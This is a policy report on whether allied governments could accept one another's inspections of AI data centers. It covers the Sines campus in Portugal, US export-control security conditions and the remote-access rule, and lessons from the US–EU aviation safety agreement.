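# Mutual Recognition of AI Data-Center Inspections Among Allied Governments

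## What mutual recognition of inspections means for AI data centers

Under mutual recognition, each state accepts another's inspections or certificates as if they were its own. Governments use it mostly for traded goods, so that manufacturers do not have to repeat tests, and such agreements have multiplied since the World Trade Organization began work in 1995. Some states also apply it to professional qualifications and to decisions in criminal cases. For AI data centers, which house the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models, one government's inspectors would visit a site and the allied governments with a stake in it would accept the result.

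A campus at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, involves three such governments. Microsoft rents computing capacity there from Nscale, a British company, according to Portugal Global's *Microsoft to rent Nscale AI data center in Portugal*. Nscale owns the chips, which the American company Nvidia designed, and Nscale (2026) puts the number in the first building at more than 12,600. *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of such sites, estimates that these equal about 32,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. It projects the equivalent of 472,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2027. The site is small for now compared with Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest by computing power, which has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count. The planned expansion would bring Sines to about a third of that. It would then meet most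 definitions of a frontier data center, which is a facility with enough AI chips to train or serve the most capable models.

Portugal is the host state because the data center stands on its territory. Its law governs the building, and its police would investigate a theft there. The United States has a stake because Sines has an American tenant, American chips that fall under US export rules, and quite possibly American models in storage. Britain has less at stake, but a British company holds the hardware and decides who may touch it. Each government would have grounds to send its own inspection team.

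### Security and safety

Racks of chips fill most of an AI data center. A fast internal network connects them so that thousands can work on one model, while separate management systems assign jobs, install updates and control who can log in. Storage holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also lists proprietary software and training data as valuable assets. According to the paper, an intruder might steal these assets, sabotage the site, or keep covert access to watch or manipulate the systems.

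A stolen chip leaves an empty slot, so an inspector can detect the theft by counting chips against a register. The risk of theft depends partly on the product. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the inspector has to judge whether the controls around them would have stopped a copy, or at least recorded it.

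A security inspection checks whether a facility protects its chips, model weights and systems from theft, diversion and sabotage. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, suggests baseline standards for facility access, personnel screening and the vetting of incoming hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that inspectors also look for tampering with the chips, including any built-in features that report a chip's location. Such inspections cannot cover every danger. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, and Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety.

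Safety inspectors check which models a company trains or runs at the facility and whether it has the required tests and safeguards in place. They also check whether the company has declared everything. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

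A site can pass a security inspection and fail a safety inspection, or the reverse. A well-guarded building may house a training run that no regulator knows about, and a thoroughly tested model may sit on a server that any maintenance contractor can reach. The inspections also require different skills. Security inspectors need to understand locks, networks and staff vetting, while much model testing can be done without visiting the building. The two can also conflict, because a security officer wants as few people as possible near the weights and a safety evaluator may ask for access to them. Allies could therefore reasonably accept one another's security inspections while doing their own safety inspections, or the reverse.

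### What kind of check a state would be accepting

An inspection checks a particular thing at a particular time, such as whether the cage around the servers locks or the serial numbers match the register. An audit examines the system that produces those conditions, mostly through records and interviews. An auditor at Sines might ask how the operator grants badges and whether it cancels them when people leave. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a site, product or organization meets a named standard, usually for a fixed period.

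Accreditation is a formal finding that an inspection or certification body is competent and impartial. A peer audit can serve a similar purpose for a government inspectorate. Inspectors from one state examine the inspectorate of another, often by following its staff through a real inspection. Writers on AI do not always distinguish between these terms. Belfield's discussion of "data centre audits", for example, ranges from anonymized usage reports to visits by regulators.

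### From shared reports to common rules

Suppose Portugal had an inspectorate for AI data centers and had inspected the data center at Sines, and the United States were the accepting state, meaning the state that relies on another's inspection. The two governments could cooperate to different degrees.

In the shallowest form of mutual recognition, Portugal sends the United States its inspection report. The United States gives up no decisions, and may read the report, ignore it or send its own team the following week. Portugal and the operator bear most of the risk, because two governments now hold a report describing a sensitive site.

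Reliance goes a step further. American officials use the Portuguese findings as evidence but still make their own decision. They might accept the report's account of the fences and guards and use their own visit to inspect the management network. They keep their full legal authority and can rely on one report and reject the next, but they no longer see for themselves the parts of the site they chose to skip.

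Under mutual recognition, the United States treats a data center that passed a Portuguese inspection as if it had passed an American one. It gives up deciding for itself whether the site meets the standard, and it can no longer reinspect just to be sure. European Union law shows how far this can go. In justice and home affairs, member states must presume that the others respect fundamental rights, and the EU's Court of Justice held in Opinion 2/13 that they may not check except in exceptional circumstances. An agreement on data centers could allow wider exceptions, but each one would bring back some of the repeat inspections that recognition was meant to avoid.

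Governments can recognize each other's inspections without changing their own rules. In many trade agreements, the exporting country's laboratories test goods against the importing country's requirements, so the importer accepts a foreign check of its own standard. Similarly, Portuguese inspectors could use an American checklist at Sines. Equivalence is a more demanding step, a finding that two different sets of rules or inspectorates give the same level of protection. If the rules were found equivalent, Portuguese inspectors would apply Portuguese or European requirements, and the United States would no longer choose what they look for. If American rules required a background check that Portuguese employment law did not allow, the United States would have to decide whether another safeguard, such as closer supervision of staff, gave the same protection, and revisit the decision whenever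 either side changed its rules.

Harmonization makes states' rules the same. The accepting state can no longer amend its standard alone, which could matter a good deal in a field where the threats and the hardware change every year. Harmonization also does not oblige any state to accept a foreign inspection, so two states with identical rules may still distrust each other's inspectors and both send teams. The EU's treaties use common rules to support recognition. In criminal matters, they allow minimum rules "to the extent necessary to facilitate mutual recognition". Allies might likewise agree on a short common core of rules for data centers, accept each other's checks of that core, and leave the rest to national law.

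Belfield proposes a different structure, in which an international agency harmonizes and monitors the national regimes, and states without a certified regime cannot import advanced chips. The agency would assess each country's regime, so allies would not have to assess each other's in pairs. Every member would have to trust the agency, including members that are not close allies.

### What recognition offers and what it risks

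The most obvious benefit of mutual recognition is fewer inspections. If three governments are interested in Sines, one inspection can replace three. The accepting states still have to examine the Portuguese inspectorate, but they can do that every few years rather than for every building, so recognition saves more work as the number of sites grows. That number seems likely to rise. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Compute Coalition* argues that the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone and should spread it among allies. Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, likewise look to partnerships abroad. Recognition also makes better use of the few people who understand both AI hardware and the methods of foreign intelligence services, because three governments no longer have to send them to the same building.

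Lawfare observes that US regulators have no jurisdiction over data centers overseas. A foreign team enters by consent or contract, while the host can write a right of entry into its own law. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a government can also more easily inspect a company that has sunk capital into its territory than one that serves it from another continent.

Every inspector learns a data center's layout, its guard routine and perhaps the names of its customers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes these sites as likely targets for China and Russia. An operator therefore has reason to prefer one inspection team to three, and a host state may not want foreign officials inside a building that holds its own government's data.

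However, a state that accepts a partner's inspections also takes on the risk that the partner missed a fault. Portuguese inspectors might overlook a remote maintenance connection at Sines, and American officials might rely on their approval to let a company store its model weights there. If someone then stole the weights through that connection, the harm would not be limited to Portugal, because the thief could run the model anywhere.

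The host's interests may also differ from those of the state that accepts its inspections. Brookings notes that governments may have lawful powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter operations, and that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence frameworks. A host inspectorate might therefore honestly certify that no outsider has covert access to a site, yet omit that another arm of the same government has a legal right to demand access, which could be what the accepting state most wants to know.

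Competition for investment adds a milder pressure. In the Carnegie Endowment's economic model, time was the most important supply-side lever policymakers have for attracting data centers, so a slow, thorough inspection puts the host country at some disadvantage. Under mutual recognition, an operator can choose the country with the quickest inspectors, and the other governments have already agreed to accept the result.

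### No agreement as of December 2026

No public agreement commits any government to recognize another's inspections of AI data centers. The nearest recent pact is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. Officials from the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar signed it. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that it aims to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. It provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Portugal did not sign, so the declaration does not include all three governments with an interest in Sines.

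The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the security of AI supply chains. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries in the group plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused. Portugal is linked to it through the EU, for which the Commission signed the founding declaration (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Working groups of this sort could one day draft an inspection agreement, but that is speculation.

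Existing proposals also lack detail. The Carnegie Endowment's paper lists "mutual recognition of safety tests to simplify approvals" among possible policies, and separately suggests that partners maintain shared standards on data-center security. It develops neither idea, and testing a model is different from inspecting a building.

The gap exists partly because states have little to recognize yet. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the United States has no single comprehensive framework for data centers. It has partial measures, such as the physical, cyber and personnel security standards that BIS, its export-control bureau, set in early 2025 for operators seeking a trusted status. A government can hardly ask an ally to accept its inspection results before it inspects its own frontier data centers under a settled standard.

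Aviation authorities, medicines regulators and the states that accept one another's Common Criteria certificates, which cover the security of IT products, already have decades of experience with mutual recognition. The same four questions apply to their agreements and to any future agreement on AI data centers.

- What standard does the inspector apply? It has to be precise enough that two competent teams at the same site would reach the same result, and it has to state whether it covers security, safety or both.
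- Who judges the inspectors? An accreditation body, a partner's peer audit or an international agency could do it. If nobody does, the accepting state will learn of a weak inspectorate from its first serious failure.
- What information do the parties share? A bare certificate protects the site's secrets but gives the accepting state nothing to check. A full report lists the site's weaknesses and is worth stealing in its own right.
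- How does a state withdraw recognition? It may need to suspend a single certificate, a whole inspectorate or the entire agreement, and to do so quickly. A regulator can recall a faulty product from the shops, but nobody can recall a copied model.

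## How the United States checks data centers abroad

The United States checks foreign data centers mainly through export controls. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can attach conditions to their sale. To get the chips, an operator agrees to let US officials inspect its data center. The right to inspect comes from the sale, not from the host state's law, so it weakens if the operator has less need for American chips.

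### Trusted status in exchange for inspection

Exporters normally need a license from BIS to ship controlled goods to a country on its lists. Since 2007 BIS has also approved Validated End Users, which are designated entities in eligible countries that can receive such goods under a general authorization instead of a license (BIS, 2025). The program at first covered only China and India, and many of its members ran semiconductor plants.

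In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened its Validated End User program to data centers. An operator that passed one long review could then receive chips for a named site without a fresh license each time. BIS expected ten applications, according to *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024). Data centers could apply only if they were in countries where advanced AI chips already needed an export license. Countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS labels D:5 and which include China, were excluded. Exports to most close allies needed no license, so the operator at Sines would have had no reason to apply, and US officials would have had no right under the program to visit. The program suited places such as the Gulf states, where Washington was willing to sell chips but worried about where they would end up.

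Applicants had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it, and disclose any dealings with organizations on US sanctions or export blacklists. They explained who could enter the building and who could log in, how they vetted staff, how the network was laid out, and how they would keep out prohibited suppliers' equipment. They also had to state how much computing power each end use required, which lets a reviewer compare declared and actual use. If a customer's stated work needs a thousand chips but it occupies five thousand, the declaration is incomplete.

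US agencies also considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An operator could not supply these, so its national government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments. The agencies also weighed the host's export controls and its adherence to multilateral control regimes. They were judging whether the government was reliable, not agreeing to accept its findings. The host did not have to inspect anything, and BIS did not offer to reduce its own checks where a host inspected well.

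An End-User Review Committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decides on admission and removal. It must vote unanimously to admit an end user but needs only a majority to remove one, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the committee's procedures. The committee has removed three chip companies in China, which are units of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. BIS announced the removals in September 2025, and they took effect at the end of December. Samsung and SK hynix are South Korean, so ownership in an allied country did not protect the status of a site elsewhere.

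Every data-center applicant agreed in advance to on-site reviews by US officials. The committee could request a visit before approval, and BIS could visit afterward to check whether the operator was meeting its conditions. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the regulation behind the program, sets no schedule for these visits, but it requires operators to report twice a year. Routine oversight therefore consists mostly of reading these reports, which cover the operator's chip inventory, when the chips arrived and who received them, how the operator is using its computing power, and how much each customer is using.

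Under the same regulation, the inspection right depends closely on trade policy. If BIS stops requiring a license for a chip in a given country, the operator no longer has to meet the conditions attached to that chip, although records of earlier shipments stay open to review. A decision in Washington can therefore end a site's security commitments even when nothing at the site has changed. Inspections under the host's own law would not lapse for this reason, which is one of the better arguments for having the host inspect and the United States recognize the result.

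### The security conditions of January 2025

Under the October 2024 rule, BIS set conditions site by site. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a common standard and sorted countries into three groups. According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter hostile to the rule, a small group of close allies had unrestricted access, embargoed countries had none, and more than 120 countries in between faced caps on computing power. The group with unrestricted access included Britain but not Portugal, even though Portugal is a NATO member.

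The rule also created two kinds of trusted status. Companies headquartered in the inner group could seek universal status, which let them build in many countries. National status covered a single country. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a US government bulletin, it was open to companies based or located almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group. To get it, operators from outside the inner group also needed an arrangement between their government and the United States, and they could lose their status if either side ended the arrangement.

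Nscale, the British owner of the chips at Sines, could have applied for universal status. It would then have had to keep no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the inner group, and no more than 25 percent in all such countries combined. To keep its 12,600 chips in Portugal within the 7 percent limit, Nscale would have needed about 180,000 chips of the same power in total.

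Both kinds of operator had to meet the nineteen-item list of conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. Several items concerned ownership. Operators could have no ties to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that BIS restricts, and had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed countries. They also had to report investments from those countries, although a company traded on an inner-group exchange could leave out holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. BIS assessed foreign influence using the criteria that the US government applies to contractors with access to classified information. A host inspectorate could check the local shareholder register as well as anyone, but assessing counterintelligence concerns about owners and managers, which were also on the list,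 requires information that even allies share selectively.

The building requirements were specific and quick to check. Server areas could not have windows. The operator needed either guards patrolling around the clock or perimeter sensors with a response within 15 minutes. BIS took other requirements from the Defense Department's construction criteria for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

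Operators also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips. BIS did not say who might seize them, but a host government is an obvious candidate because it has police and courts. That government's inspectors would be in an odd position if they had to certify that the site was protected against their own state.

BIS based its computer security requirements on NIST 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls, at the level of FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US program for approving cloud services. It added nine controls, including tests in which a team tries to get past the building's entrances. It gave model weights the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Operators also had to install protections against hardware and software tampering, and to analyze who might attack the site, where it was weak, how likely an attack was and how much harm it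 could do.

The strictest conditions applied to the weights of advanced closed models, which had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out how much outgoing data it needed to function, then monitor and cap the flow. If the weights could still leak out within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined channel, such as one for submitting queries to the model.

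That is a low threshold. A terabyte, a plausible size for the weights of a large model, takes six months to transfer at about 63 kilobytes per second, far slower than a home broadband line. Most useful interfaces would therefore have needed the narrow channel. The condition is also hard to inspect consistently, because two assessors could disagree about what rate an interface at the same site needs for its legitimate work.

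Anyone with unescorted access to the site had to pass vetting. BIS advised operators to exclude people who had worked for the government, intelligence services or military of an arms-embargoed country, and to vet those who had worked for its companies more closely. If an ally's employment law forbade such exclusions, its inspectors would have to choose between enforcing that law and enforcing the American condition.

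Operators had to submit a chip count for each facility every February 1 and August 1. The count had to include both installed chips and those in transit, and account for losses through damage, failure, relocation and resale. Operators had 30 days to report theft or tampering during shipment, and had to keep their records for five years. The chip count is probably the easiest condition to delegate to a foreign inspectorate, because the result does not depend on who does the counting.

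A few conditions governed how the chips could be used. Operators needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the inner group, but they could fine-tune those models there if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. They also had to prevent uses that enabled human rights abuses. No condition required tests of a model's dangerous capabilities or its safeguards. Supplement No. 10 was a standard for security inspections and contained very little that a safety inspector could apply.

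### An American standard and American-approved assessors

Each year an outside assessor had to attest that the site met the computer-security controls, and BIS could see the attestation. BIS accepted only assessors that FedRAMP's program office had accredited and recognized, and that had already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. It made no exception for allied territory, so a German operator with universal status would have needed one of these assessors for a data center in Frankfurt, even if the site was already certified under C5, the German government's cloud-security scheme. The other guidance operators had to follow was also American, from the National Security Agency on deploying AI systems and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on insider threats.

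BIS can read a FedRAMP attestation without first learning a foreign scheme, and it can compare a site in Frankfurt with one in Abu Dhabi. It also knows what an assessor had to do to qualify. But an allied government might object to an assessor approved by the United States, and its operators would pay for two audits that largely overlap.

BIS was prepared to let private firms do the yearly check, and kept control by deciding which firms could do it. An ally could therefore ask BIS to also accept assessors whom the ally accredits and who use the same American checklist. This would be a fairly modest request, because the United States would still write the standard and would give up only its sole authority to approve assessors. It could also ask to examine the ally's accreditation body before agreeing.

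### Rescission without a trial

No operator ever had to meet the January 2025 conditions. The Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS (2025) gave companies until May 15 to comply, and until January 15, 2026 for the conditions on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US partners and allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still listed the conditions in August 2026. The standard therefore has no track record to show how an American-approved assessor would perform at an allied site, or how often two such assessors would disagree.

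BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the rescission formal on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also abolished the export classification for AI model weights. Supplement No. 10 had used that classification to identify the models whose weights needed special protection. Without it, the most specific weight-security conditions in US export law would not apply to any model, even if an operator chose to follow them.

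The effect on the older data-center program is less clear. Gayed writes that BIS removed the data-center framework from § 748.15, but elsewhere in the article describes only the end of its caps. BIS's own summary mentions rescinding the Diffusion Rule, which came three months after the program. If BIS undid only the later changes, the October 2024 version is back in force, with its customer lists, host-government assurances and on-site reviews. If it removed the whole framework, operators can no longer apply for a standing trusted status. BIS can still attach conditions, including visits, to individual licenses.

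Two projects in the Gulf rely partly on private arrangements. KAUST, a research university in Saudi Arabia, has a third-party security consultant, and the Emirati AI company G42 has its own compliance framework. The main public account of both comes from a consultancy that works on their compliance and so has a commercial interest in presenting them as sound. A resident consultant can watch a site far more closely than an official who visits once a year. But a consultant's report is not an inspection by the Saudi or Emirati state. If the United States accepts such reports, it is relying on a contractor, so neither project sets a precedent for recognizing another government's inspectorate.

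### Checking the customers

With the November 2026 rule, BIS shifted its focus from how operators guard their chips to who rents them. Since 2009 it had held that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they could not buy. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. An operator also needs a license if it takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online retailers use, are exempt.

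BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its operations. An H100 is rated at a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, or little more than 2 percent of the computing power in the first building at Sines. Facilities that work together over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites.

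The license requirements for the chips themselves depend on the country, and in some places on the nationality of the company.

| Location of the data center | License for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries (group D:5, including China) and Macau | Required |
| Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Required, as before the Diffusion Rule |
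| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports |
| Most other countries, including Portugal and Britain | Required only if the chips will serve restricted customers above the threshold |

In the five named countries, which BIS considers a higher-than-normal diversion risk, the parent company's nationality determines whether a license is needed. Microsoft could bring chips to a data center in Malaysia without a license if the exporter filed its reports, which Gayed describes as monthly. Nscale would need a license for the same chips in the same building. The exemption does not take into account an allied company's supervision by its home government or how well Malaysia inspects data centers.

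The customer rule is now the main American control at Sines, and inspectors cannot check compliance with it by counting racks. Customers can change without any chips moving, and a customer may be a subsidiary of a subsidiary. Inspectors would need rental contracts, ownership records and logs of who ran what. Portuguese inspectors with a legal right to see these records might well do a better job than American ones, provided that competition for investment did not make them lenient.

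BIS's summary of the rule lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips and a lower standing in the US export-control system. Companies and individuals involved in the evasion could face blacklisting or temporary export bans. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five that already need licenses, after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

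The summary sets no test for when a country is tolerating evasion and offers no benefit to one that inspects well. This could distort what host countries report. Suppose Malaysian inspectors discovered that a data center was renting thousands of chips to a Chinese company through a shell firm. Reporting it might show Washington that Malaysia was diligent, or it might give Washington evidence for penalizing Malaysia. Inspectors who don't know which to expect have some reason to look less closely. Any agreement to recognize host inspections would have to protect governments that report problems at their own sites.

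### Where an ally's inspection could count

Neither § 748.15 nor Supplement No. 10 provides for an ally's inspection to replace an American one. Allied governments could influence the decision through assurances and through the strength of their export controls, which the committee considered. In the ownership checks of January 2025, BIS also considered security and information-exchange agreements between governments. The United States still made the decision, and little of this evidence concerned the condition of a particular building.

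BIS came closest to deferring to allies in its condition on storing model weights. On the most natural reading, a trusted operator could send the weights of an advanced model to another company's facility in any inner-group country without showing that the facility met the security conditions. In most other countries, the facility had to meet them, and its owner or operator had to come from the inner group. Had Microsoft held trusted status, it could have stored its weights in a rented hall in Madrid because Spain was in the inner group. Nscale's facility in Sines, Portugal, would have qualified only because Nscale is British, and only after meeting the conditions on security and staff vetting. BIS was prepared to trust Spain as a country without examining any Spanish inspectorate, which mutual recognition would require it to do first.

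Changing the American rules would need wide support in Washington. Four departments sit on the committee that admits trusted operators, and each can block an admission. The November 2026 rule came from officials above the committee, since BIS (2026) attributes its drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

Reliance would be easier to arrange. If the October 2024 program is still in force, the committee has to consider whether a site needs a visit before approval, and it can consider a range of information. It could read a report by an ally's inspectors and decide that an American visit was unnecessary. The operator would still have to agree to US visits later.

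## Aviation safety agreements

A bilateral aviation safety agreement is a treaty under which two governments accept each other's findings that aircraft designs, factories and repair workshops meet safety requirements. It goes further than anything in US export controls, because an ally's inspectors can do work that American officials would otherwise do. German officials can inspect a workshop in Hamburg on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the FAA can inspect one in Texas on behalf of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

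This trust took decades to build. According to Navhouse's *Airworthiness Agreements Between Canada and the United States* (2004), the two countries signed their first agreement on airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly safely) in 1928. When the United States signed its agreement with the EU in 2008, it already had agreements with 15 European countries. The oldest one listed in EASA's *Consolidated Version of the Agreement Between the USA and the EU* (2025) is a 1957 agreement with Spain.

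### The structure of the US–EU agreement

The treaty came into force in May 2011 and sets out the principles. Its annexes set the terms for aircraft design and production, maintenance and, since November 2020, pilot licensing and flight simulators. The FAA and EASA work out the details in manuals that they can revise without amending the treaty. The manual for aircraft designs, the Technical Implementation Procedures, last changed in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. The negotiators made the annexes binding because earlier agreements between the United States and individual European countries had left such procedures in separate documents outside the treaty, according to the European Commission (2007).

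The FAA and the European Commission co-chair a Bilateral Oversight Board, which handles disputes, amends the annexes and discusses draft rules early. Each side has one vote, and every decision needs consensus. Two technical boards, one for certification and one for maintenance, report to the Oversight Board. FAA and EASA officials run these technical boards and try to settle problems before they reach the Oversight Board.

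Under the US-EU agreement, each side accepts the other's findings but generally not its standards. EASA can rely on the FAA's finding that a wing meets a requirement, but Europe decides what the requirement is. The two sides write an annex for a field only when they agree that their rules and practices in it are compatible enough for one to make findings for the other.

The agreement also covers inspectors who do not work for a government. Both authorities let approved companies make some official findings about their own products. Each side agreed to treat the delegation system the other had when the agreement took effect as equivalent to its own, so a finding by a company's authorized staff is as valid as one by a government official. Delegation systems introduced later must first go through confidence-building measures.

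A government that disputes a partner's findings can ask for consultations, which must begin within 45 days. If consultations fail, it can give written notice and stop accepting the disputed findings 30 days later, although earlier approvals stay valid. It can also end an annex or the whole agreement with 60 days' notice. In an emergency, either side may act immediately to protect safety, provided it informs the other within 15 days.

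### From an American certificate to a European one

An American company that designs a new business jet has to apply to the FAA, because each authority takes first applications only from companies in its own territory. The company therefore cannot choose the more lenient regulator. If the design meets US requirements, the FAA issues a type certificate, the basic approval of an aircraft design.

To sell the jet in Europe, the company also needs EASA's approval. EASA validates the design by issuing its own certificate, relying as far as practicable on the FAA's evaluations, tests and inspections. It applies the standards that were in force when the company applied to the FAA, so later rule changes do not delay the project. If the company and both authorities agree, they can run a joint certification instead. The two approvals can also arrive together, without much delay on either side. Gulfstream's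 G800 received both in April 2025, according to Business Jet Traveler's *Gulfstream G500/600 and G700/800 Get Transport Canada Nods*.

The depth of EASA's review depends on how the procedures classify the product. EASA's *CS23 SEI List*, which reproduces the current criteria, puts nearly all new type certificates in the "Non-Basic" class. The exceptions are piston engines and propellers, which are normally "Basic" unless, for example, their approval depends on a new exemption or a special condition, since either could mean the home authority made an unusual judgment.

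For a Basic type certificate, the validating authority must process the application within 20 working days and may spend no more than eight working hours on it. For a Non-Basic design such as the jet, EASA may carry out at most 25 percent of the actions in a full certification, and the annex sets the same ceiling for the fee. EASA therefore has to choose what to examine, and it depends on the FAA and the manufacturer to identify new or risky features.

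| Subject | What the importing authority does |
|---|---|
| Parts, repair designs and many smaller design changes | Accepts the home authority's approval, with no application or fee |
| Basic engines, propellers and design changes | Issues its own approval after a few hours of administrative work |
| New aircraft and complex design changes | Re-examines selected points, up to 25 percent of a full certification |
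| Factories | Accepts the home authority's production approval |
| Repair stations | Issues its own certificate on the home authority's recommendation |

The annex treats the two systems of factory oversight as comparable and bars the importing authority from issuing its own production approval, so EASA does not approve the American factory. Each exported jet comes with a certificate stating that it is airworthy and matches the design that Europe approved. If the jet falls short in some respect, the FAA has to get EASA's answer on the exception before completing the certificate. The FAA also remains responsible for the design throughout its life and shares reports of failures and defects with EASA.

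ISHN's *US, Europe update aviation safety agreement* reports that a 2017 revision of the procedures let each authority accept more of the other's approvals without technical involvement. The oversight board added limits on working hours and fees in June 2018, four months before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

### Repair stations

The inspection of repair stations, the workshops that maintain aircraft or their parts, is the part of the agreement most like inspecting a data center. Inspectors visit the station, check its staff, tools and records, and return later to see whether standards have slipped.

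A workshop in Hamburg needs an FAA certificate to work on American aircraft. To get one, it must hold a European approval and meet some additional American conditions. German inspectors check both sets of requirements and send the FAA a recommendation, and the FAA issues a certificate that can cover no more than the European one. American workshops get European certificates in the same way: the FAA inspects them and sends EASA a recommendation. EASA can reject an application if the workshop does not need the certificate to service European aircraft or parts, or if EASA lacks the staff to process it.

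Legally, this is closer to reliance than to full mutual recognition, because the accepting authority still signs its own certificate and the annex preserves the FAA administrator's discretion. In practice, the FAA may have little evidence besides the German inspection, so it gets most of the savings of recognition and most of the risk.

The additional requirements are called special conditions. The two sides drew them up by comparing their maintenance rules and picking out the differences important enough to need attention. Neither side had to rewrite its law, and inspectors only had to learn a short list of foreign requirements.

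An American station must add a supplement to its manual, which the FAA checks on EASA's behalf. The supplement must describe, among other things, an independent system for monitoring quality, training in human factors, and procedures for reporting unsafe conditions to EASA. The station must also use EASA-approved data for repairs. According to Sassofia, a training company, supervisors and final inspectors at European stations must be able to read, write and understand English. European stations must also let the FAA, or the national authority acting for it, inspect their premises.

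The list can change when one side raises its standards. In February 2025 the oversight board amended the maintenance annex to cover safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and reducing hazards. An American station that wants European approval must now have a system that the FAA accepts. The annex refers stations to the FAA's voluntary program for the details. American inspectors therefore enforce a European requirement that goes beyond what the FAA asks of a station serving only American customers.

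Before an authority can inspect for its partner, it has to show that it has adequate laws, organization, staff, training, procedures and records. It also needs an active inspection program and real power over the companies it supervises. The annex originally listed the European countries whose authorities qualified, and the oversight board had to approve additions such as Romania in 2011. The board dropped the list in November 2020. EASA now assesses each national authority before that authority starts inspecting for the FAA, and the United States relies on EASA to decide which are ready instead of accepting countries one by one.

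This change also affected workshops in Europe that the FAA still inspected directly. The FAA could hand them over only after the national authority had trained enough staff in the American requirements. The handover then had to happen within two years of EASA's positive assessment.

Both sides continue to check each other's inspectors. Each year they schedule inspections of a sample of the workshops that the other oversees, chosen by risk. Each may take part in the other's quality audits and read the reports. National authorities must open their inspection files and help visitors with documents in the local language. In 2012 EASA described visits to national authorities about every two years to check how they applied the special conditions. The FAA was invited to observe. The FAA can also inspect a workshop independently if it has a specific safety concern.

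If inspectors find that a partner authority is no longer competent, the two sides first agree on a plan to fix the problem. If the authority misses the deadline, they take the problem to the maintenance board and can then suspend acceptance of the authority's findings. A government can thus stop accepting one national inspectorate's work while keeping the rest of the agreement in place.

American auditors found that practice fell short of these rules. In 2003 the US Transportation Department's inspector general examined the FAA's earlier arrangements with European countries and found that many of the inspection records the FAA received were incomplete or hard to understand, sometimes because they were in a foreign language. A 2015 audit of the US–EU agreement criticized the FAA's controls over the transfer of workshops to European inspectors and its monitoring afterward. An authority with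 full rights to check its partner's work can still learn little if it receives poor records or sends too few people.

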